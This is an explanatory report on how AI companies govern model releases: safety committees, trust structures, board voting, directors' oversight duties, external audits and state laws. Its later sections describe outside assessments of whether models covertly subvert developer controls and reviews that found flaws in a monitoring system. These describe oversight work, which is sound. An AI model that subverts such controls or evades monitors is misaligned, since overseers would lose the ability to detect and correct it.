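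In July, before the prospectus appeared, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) objected in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the trust's governing agreement was not public, that trustees served for only one year, and that shareholders had poorly understood powers to override the trust. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they were also recommending their own model. The prospectus answered part of the complaint by setting out how the trust and the founders share power. Frazier also questioned the founders' role in choosing the first trustees, which could preserve Anthropic's mission or weaken the trustees' independence.

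Under the California agreement, OpenAI's commercial company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI's nonprofit parent also holds the shares that allow it to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same rule among that state's conditions.

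OpenAI cannot end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would decide any dispute about it. The nonprofit must also give the state's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Requiring notice is weaker than requiring consent, but it prevents OpenAI from reducing the committee's authority secretly.

| Body | What it can decide | Source of its power | Main weakness |
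|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Whether a release must wait or stop | Contract, supported by the nonprofit's right to remove directors | Most members also sit on the commercial company's board |
| Anthropic's trust | Who fills four of seven board seats | Special shares | No clear role in individual releases |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Whether individual posts stay up | Contract | Its advice on policy does not bind Meta |
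| Axon's former ethics board | Nothing, since it only advised | The company's goodwill | Axon could ignore it or fail to ask |

### Members and their other loyalties

In March 2019, Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics. It closed the council about a week later, before the first meeting. Google employees had petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned.

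The council never gave any advice, so nobody can tell whether it would have supervised Google well. But its failure shows that the first appointments can destroy a board's authority before it starts work. A small appointments committee could consult employees and outside groups about candidates before the company announces them. Still, a company that rejects every controversial candidate may get a board that shares all its employees' assumptions, so the committee should be able to defend an unpopular choice.

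OpenAI's difficulty is that the same people sit on several of its boards. Its committee has been separate from management since 2024, when Altman left it. The Decoder listed the members then as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo (Quora's chief executive), Paul Nakasone (a retired general) and Nicole Seligman (a former Sony lawyer). O'Brien still counted four members in November 2025. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, although he is allowed to attend the commercial board's meetings and receives its information. The other three sit on both boards.

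These overlaps weaken the structure that the two states negotiated. The nonprofit can dismiss the commercial company's directors, but its own board is largely made up of the same people. The annual training that the California agreement requires and the rule that directors may consider only the mission guide them when the two bodies' interests conflict, but do not remove the conflict. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

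Both states required that, within a year, a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain listed that seat as vacant in its September update. The same month, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board, and he attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI presents on its website as a customer. This is a possible conflict of interest, though no evidence suggests that it has influenced a decision.

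A company starting from scratch could require most members of its safety committee to have no seat on the commercial board, no shares and no business with the company. Members also need protection after an unpopular refusal. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. A member with a one-year term may need reappointment soon after offending the company. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

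Independent members still have to understand the file they are reviewing. For the health chatbot, the committee would need a doctor and someone who can interpret error rates and confidence intervals. It should also include someone who knows the patients whom wrongful blocks would affect, because the product team may have nobody who speaks for them.

### Voting rules and real refusals

The number of votes needed to refuse a release can matter as much as who sits on the board. Suppose a board has five members who judge independently. Each has a 40% chance of objecting to a release that should not go ahead and a 10% chance of objecting to an acceptable one.

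| Votes needed to refuse | Chance of refusing a bad release | Chance of refusing an acceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 41% |
| Two | 66% | 8% |
| Three | 32% | 1% |

With a simple majority, the board would stop only about a third of bad releases. If any one member could refuse a release, the board would also stop two in five acceptable releases. A reasonable compromise would let any two members delay a release for two weeks while they obtain more evidence, and require three votes for a lasting refusal. Real members all read the same file and may overlook the same problem, so the voting rules would differ less in practice than they do in the table.

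The rules must also settle what happens without a majority. OpenAI's four-member committee, for example, could split two to two. A tie stops a release that needs the committee's approval, but the release goes ahead if the committee has to vote to halt it. The California agreement mentions both an approval right and a power to halt, but has no rule for ties. OpenAI has not published the contract between the nonprofit and the commercial company, which may contain one.

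According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's chief executive or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The committee can intervene. For a long time no outsider knew whether it ever had, and in November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien, saying the committee's proceedings were confidential.

Kolter testified in May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reported this from the courtroom. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models, and Kolter reported no resistance from the company. His testimony is the best available evidence that the committee does more than approve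 what management puts in front of it. But Kolter did not identify the models or the reasons in the published testimony, so outsiders cannot tell a serious refusal from a short wait for a missing document.

The committee's role in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is unknown. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers, but neither it nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the committee. The committee may have pressed for the decision, or management may only have informed it afterwards. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes hold back its own model, but it does not show whether the committee could stop a release that management wanted.

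Meta's Oversight Board is much more open. It publishes its decisions with reasons, so outsiders can criticise them and compare them with later ones. Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board has made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that, by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That percentage is hard to interpret because it combines full and partial adoption, and a board can raise it by recommending easy changes. Critics have accused the Board of avoiding controversial decisions.

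Obeying a ruling about one post also has little effect on Meta's business. A company that obeys 200 such rulings might still resist an order to cancel a product in which it has invested heavily. However, the Board's practice of publishing its reasons would work well for a safety committee. The committee could publish the date of each refusal, the harm it feared, the vote and what the company changed, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

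Even a binding approval rule fails if a product reaches users before the board considers it. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve new models. According to press reports, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised the use of a model that had not been through the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she conceded the model did not pose a huge risk, but said companies need to establish reliable habits before their technology becomes more powerful.

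Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another attempt to avoid review. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified under oath that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony may concern a different model from the one in India.

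Engineers can make this kind of bypass harder by having the release software require a recorded approval from the board's secretary, so that an executive's spoken assurance is not enough. Where a partner also runs the model, as Microsoft did, the licence has to require the same approval. Otherwise the partner could release the model without the board's approval.

OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

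A later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, so it was not a dispute over a release. But it shows that employees and investors can reverse a legal decision if the company cannot function without them. The board also did little to persuade them. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the director Ilya Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman, yet the public announcement contained almost no detail.

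A board should therefore have milder powers it can use early and often. A two-week delay to one model is much easier for employees and investors to accept than the loss of their chief executive. The board should also agree in advance who will explain a refusal to the staff, and have the evidence ready in a form it can publish.

### Time, staff and information

Axon's ethics board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact between them. That might be enough for general advice, but not for approving releases. Suppose a company has 12 major releases a year, and each member of a five-person board spends two days reading the evidence and one day in discussion for each release. That is 36 days a year for each member, or 180 in total, not counting incident investigations. A company that expects this much work from busy people has to pay them. Preferably, it would set the money aside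 in advance, as Meta does, so that it cannot use their pay to influence them.

Members also need staff who work for the board. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Kolter's testimony as Lopatto and Field reported it, but the commercial company manages them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing that company. The California agreement entitles the nonprofit to the people and resources it reasonably requires from the commercial company, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee has used this right.

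Not For Private Gain also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company as the part that "ensures safety". The campaign takes this as evidence that the nonprofit's leaders neglect oversight. It is weaker evidence than the campaign suggests, because Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety *research*.

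The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team also raises the question of who can give the committee an overall assessment. OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded the team, but both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now have separate responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Constantin concludes that no single team has the whole picture. OpenAI replied that the research leaders for these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems.

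If OpenAI is right, somebody does have the whole picture, but the committee may then depend on one executive's summary, which could leave out disagreements among the specialists. The committee should be able to question the biological and cyber specialists separately, without their manager present, and to have its own staff examine the original test results.

OpenAI's earlier board had trouble getting information. The former director Tasha McCauley testified that the directors were not confident they knew enough to make informed decisions, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Gold and Delouya report that directors and executives also described Altman resisting the board's oversight. When Musk's lawyer put such accusations to him, Altman mostly said he was not aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony. Musk owns a competing AI company, and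 his lawyers chose testimony that helped his case, but any part-time board risks having the problem McCauley described.

Senior managers at OpenAI brief the current committee on safety evaluations for major releases, according to The Decoder. These briefings are useful, but the people who want the release choose what goes into them. Besides meeting the head of internal audit alone, a board can have its staff check the full data behind one in ten releases, chosen at random. It can also give employees a confidential way to report that a briefing was misleading. For an automated reviewer, the board should see each product's miss rate and wrongful-block rate, with uncertainty intervals, and every case where an executive overruled the risk function.

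### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors who never ask for such information may also break the law. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight. It takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments for patient referrals. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty in either of two situations:

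- They completely fail to set up a system that would report problems to them.
- They set up such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so remain unaware of problems that need their attention.

Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. A poor decision is not enough, nor is a harmful product that got past a reporting system the directors took seriously. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest claim in company law for a plaintiff to win.

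Some claims have nevertheless survived an early request for dismissal. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned contaminated Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. The court let the case proceed because the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, the company's central risk. In 2021, a court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million, so no trial established whether the directors were liable.

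By analogy, directors of a company that sells a health chatbot would be in a weak position if they had never asked how often its reviewer passed dangerous advice. They would be much safer if they had received and questioned the miss rate every month, then approved a release that turned out badly. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the doctrine to ordinary business risks that don't involve breaking the law. A chatbot's answer can harm someone without breaking any law, so it is unclear how far the duty would cover an ethics reviewer.

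The doctrine does little for an injured person, who has to rely on other law. Directors owe the duty to the company, so shareholders normally sue on its behalf and any damages go to it. For a Delaware nonprofit such as OpenAI's parent, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Enforcing the parent's duties may therefore depend largely on whether that office has the time and information to act.

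A board can satisfy much of the *Caremark* test on paper, with a committee, a reporting schedule and regular minutes, and still approve every release. To make the minutes useful, the secretary should record the error rates the directors saw, the questions they asked, the answers they received and any objections they overruled.

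## Having outsiders check the reviewer and the board

The secretary of a safety committee can record every error rate the directors saw, but cannot certify that management showed them the worst one. Everyone inside the company has this problem. When a product team says its test results are complete, or a chief executive says the board heard the bad news, they are vouching for their own work or a colleague's. An outsider has less to lose by contradicting them, but needs access to the records that would show whether they are wrong.

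An auditor can find wrong figures in the board's papers by tracing each figure to its source, but finding what management left out requires starting from the raw records and checking whether they appear in the papers. Suppose the health chatbot's company logged several hundred serious test failures and incidents last year. The auditor draws 30 at random and looks for each one in the papers that the safety committee received. If 6 are missing, the auditor can estimate that about 20% of the year's serious failures and incidents never reached the committee, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 37%. Some omissions may have good explanations, so the auditor should ask about each of the six.

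The same method shows whether staff followed the release procedure. The auditor picks releases from the software's own log and asks to see the board's approval for each. Picking from the list of approvals would miss any release that bypassed the board.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

Companies use the word "audit" for several kinds of work. Testing a model measures how it behaves. An outsider might run the health chatbot's reviewer on 300 violations that the company has never seen and report the miss rate. Auditing a process examines what people did, for example whether an executive overruled an objection without giving reasons. Certifying compliance means declaring that a company complies with a law, an industry standard or its own framework.

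A good result in one of these checks is weak evidence about the others. A reviewer can have a low miss rate even though the team skipped the approval, and a company can follow its procedure exactly even though the procedure ignores the harm that matters. In its account of external testing, OpenAI similarly separates reviews of its methods, in which outsiders assess how it evaluates and interprets risk, from probing by subject experts, who try the model on real tasks in their field.

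Testing needs the least access, and a company can sometimes arrange it without revealing secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI tested the model without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Both parties could approve the code before the encrypted questions and weights entered a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results of its run.

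This test makes it harder for a company to cite secrecy as a reason to refuse a simple evaluation. But an enclave does not help with a process audit, because an auditor has to read internal messages and talk to people to learn why a manager dismissed a warning.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let outside assessors work with some of its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research lab that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

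| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | One training run; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is still open |
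| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessing the third claim depends heavily on access, since Apollo can search for attempts only in the records it receives. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they could be unfavourable.

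Under the terms in Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes, Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

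A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues repeated a test until the model passed. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the test records lie outside the agreed scope, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also makes the scope of the records more important, because an assessor with few records can confirm very little.

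METR will have more freedom to choose its own priorities and experiments, but within a narrower scope, the selected training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is smaller than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. thezvi adds that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

Most of this work tests models or reviews test methods. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest to such a check is a follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. None of the announced assignments audits what management tells the board's Safety and Security Committee.

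### The September pledge

OpenAI had promised more two months earlier. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, collects objections to the program that followed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

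Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that management hid something probably won't do so on those terms. Three employees who had worked on safety also lost their jobs before the announcement. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

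OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that the attestation process lets them use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking current safety claims.

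The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Employees whom OpenAI has dismissed have a reason to judge it harshly, but the restrictions they object to appear in Apollo's own terms. It is less certain whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only postponed it. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

Some restrictions also have a good reason. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. To guard against this in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. Such precautions protect secrets without limiting whom an assessor may question, so they do not explain the list of approved employees.

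GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper published nine days after the pledge, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating problems. It also recommends that assessors cover the monitoring of agents inside the company, the permissions those agents hold, and model alignment. OpenAI's pilots cover much of model alignment and part of the monitoring of agents. Engagements of six weeks and four months are not continuous, and a company could behave differently while the assessors are there.

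Anthropic has also opened some of its internal work to outsiders. METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks before, Anthropic's own document for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

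METR was thus able to publish an uncomfortable conclusion. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this acceleration, and METR said the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk. Readers therefore have to take part of the argument on trust. The investigation is substantial outside scrutiny, but it covers only one question and is still not the standing access that Anthropic pledged.

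### What the law requires of large developers

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may lose only its reputation. Several laws now add penalties, but mainly for developers of the most powerful models. A firm that builds a health chatbot on another company's model will usually have to arrange its own audit.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that covers, among other things, how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an audit. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

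SB 53 requires a large developer to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a danger, and to share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An outsider could check this quite easily by comparing the reports in the system with the papers the directors received.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, explains the reasoning behind the law. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies power to verify it. This avoids setting technical rules that may soon be out of date. It works only if somebody has the skill and access to verify the evidence, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

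New York's RAISE Act follows the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. If auditors may check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily.

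Two Californian bills concern AI auditors. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have the state recognise private organisations that certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. Legislators have amended both bills, so a company should check their current text and status before relying on either.

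The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed commitments on governance. Companies sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories assign separate responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance to the board. This division of responsibility resembles the three lines model. Signatories also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

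The exception for a failed search may matter because few organisations can do this work. A developer that starts looking a month before launch will probably find nobody free, so it should book the evaluator when it plans the model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 makes a company's own framework legally binding, which raises the question of who decides what the framework means. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the release broke the law. Nolan (2026) sets out the arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

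The Midas Project argued as follows:

1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires particular safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.
2. OpenAI classified this model as High.
3. It released the model, apparently without those safeguards.
4. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework, so the release was a violation.

OpenAI disputed the first step. It said the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. OpenAI's tests had found no long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

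Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That is a strong point because SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks, so OpenAI could have published the narrower rule first and then followed it. Instead, it interpreted its own obligation in the same release that depended on that interpretation, when it had the most to gain from a narrow reading.

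The factual question is no easier. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on tests that it expects to reflect that ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. An outside tester could have helped with this question before the release. A company also needs to name someone to decide what the words of the framework mean, because no test can determine that.

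The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the claim, and the state does not appear to have announced any finding on it. Companies can still learn from the claim. Before a framework takes effect, an outsider should try to apply it to several hypothetical releases and mark every clause on which two careful readers disagree. For the health chatbot, "serious medical advice must go to a doctor" would fail this test, while a list of drug classes would probably pass.

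### Incidents that only the company can count

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 may be hard to use for such incidents. Its reporting rule, for instance, covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury.

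According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation and surrender profits, and it also seeks court orders. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or affected person. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

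The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that the true extent of the violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency. An outsider with access to the logs could test that allegation.

An auditor can estimate the total number of incidents the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population, by taking two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Suppose a company reports 80 incidents. The auditor searches the logs without using the company's list and finds 40, of which 30 are on the list. The company therefore recorded three quarters of the incidents in the auditor's sample. If that share holds generally, the total is 80 / 0.75, or about 107. The auditor found 10 of the unreported incidents, which leaves about 17 that neither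 the company nor the auditor found.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both find mainly the conspicuous incidents, the estimate is too low. The auditor should therefore use different methods from the company's, such as interviewing staff or reading complaints from affected outsiders. Limiting the auditor to a list of approved interviewees would weaken the check.

### The White House accord and a planned standards body

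President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. In principle, these measures cover everyone from the people who run a control to the directors who oversee it. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

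ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements fulfill part of that commitment. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect subversive models, and METR may return to study the monitoring system, but nobody yet has the job of auditing all the company's controls and reporting to the board. A company can reasonably begin with pilots, but the test will be whether it then appoints an auditor whose work continues after an embarrassing result.

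The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor should measure controls against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body for AI safety without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A shared standard could end the current practice of a company agreeing different terms with each assessor, and it would let readers compare reports. But the companies could set requirements they already meet. An honest auditor would then certify all of them, and the public would learn very little from the certificates.

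OpenAI has published its view of what outsiders should do. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, which include time to fix findings before publication. Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1, issued by the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy.

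Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit and engineers can fix. It treats most flaws in a model's behaviour as a separate category. This distinction is useful for any company's contract with outsiders. Publishing a security hole early can help an attacker, while a long delay in reporting that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice mainly protects the company. For behavioural flaws like that, a week or two should be enough to correct factual errors in the report.

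### Testing whether an auditor is independent

The people who choose and pay an auditor can influence the result without asking for anything improper, because an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many of the November assessments, OpenAI can approve each member of the team and choose which staff the team speaks to. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also reports that OpenAI selects the staff available to Apollo.

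OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work. A board should not count that work as independent assurance, though it is no less useful to engineers, who need help finding faults.

Financial auditing had a similar problem. Enron's auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company and failed to stop its accounting fraud. In 2002, the US Congress made the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit, and set up a public body to inspect audit firms. An AI company can copy the first two measures without waiting for a law. Its safety committee could hire the assessor for three years at a fee fixed in advance, much as Meta funded its Oversight Board in advance.

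The right to publish has varied across reviews of OpenAI. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. For the July pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions improves on that arrangement.

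A company's right to approve publication distorts the public record even if every published sentence is true. Suppose outsiders complete ten assessments, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of the three. Readers then see one unfavourable report out of eight (12.5%) instead of three out of ten (30%). A contract should therefore require the assessor to announce each assessment when it begins, so that readers can notice a missing report. The assessor should also publish a list of the requests that the company refused, with the company's reasons.

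Outsiders need enough time to examine the material they are given. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Models often share errors, so people should check a random sample of whatever such agents dismiss.

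Readers can also be misled if they don't know the limits of an outside investigation. METR (2026) explains in its report on the attack that it did not see OpenAI's own account before publication and that confirming that account was outside its task. Somebody who knows only that METR investigated might assume it had seen and confirmed the account. Similarly, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities from the July pilot that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. The contract should pay for a retest, like the one Apollo did of Claude Code's auto mode, because a fault remains a risk until somebody has tested the repair.

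Finding anyone to check the auditors is hard because the field is small. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and her colleagues lists among its authors a member of Transluce, one person who has since joined Anthropic, and another who now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. One of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses all this, and such experience is valuable, but people who may later work for a company have a reason not to offend it. OpenAI's announcement has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A board should ask how long the cooling-off period lasts and whether it also stops the company from hiring its assessors.

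The board can test an auditor with seeded cases, as a company tests its own staff. Before the audit, the risk function prepares a copy of the records with 20 known gaps, such as a release without an approval or an incident missing from the board's papers. If the auditor finds 16, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. An auditor who finds only three should not certify anything. The auditor has to agree to such a test in advance without knowing when it will happen, and the false records must never reach the real board.
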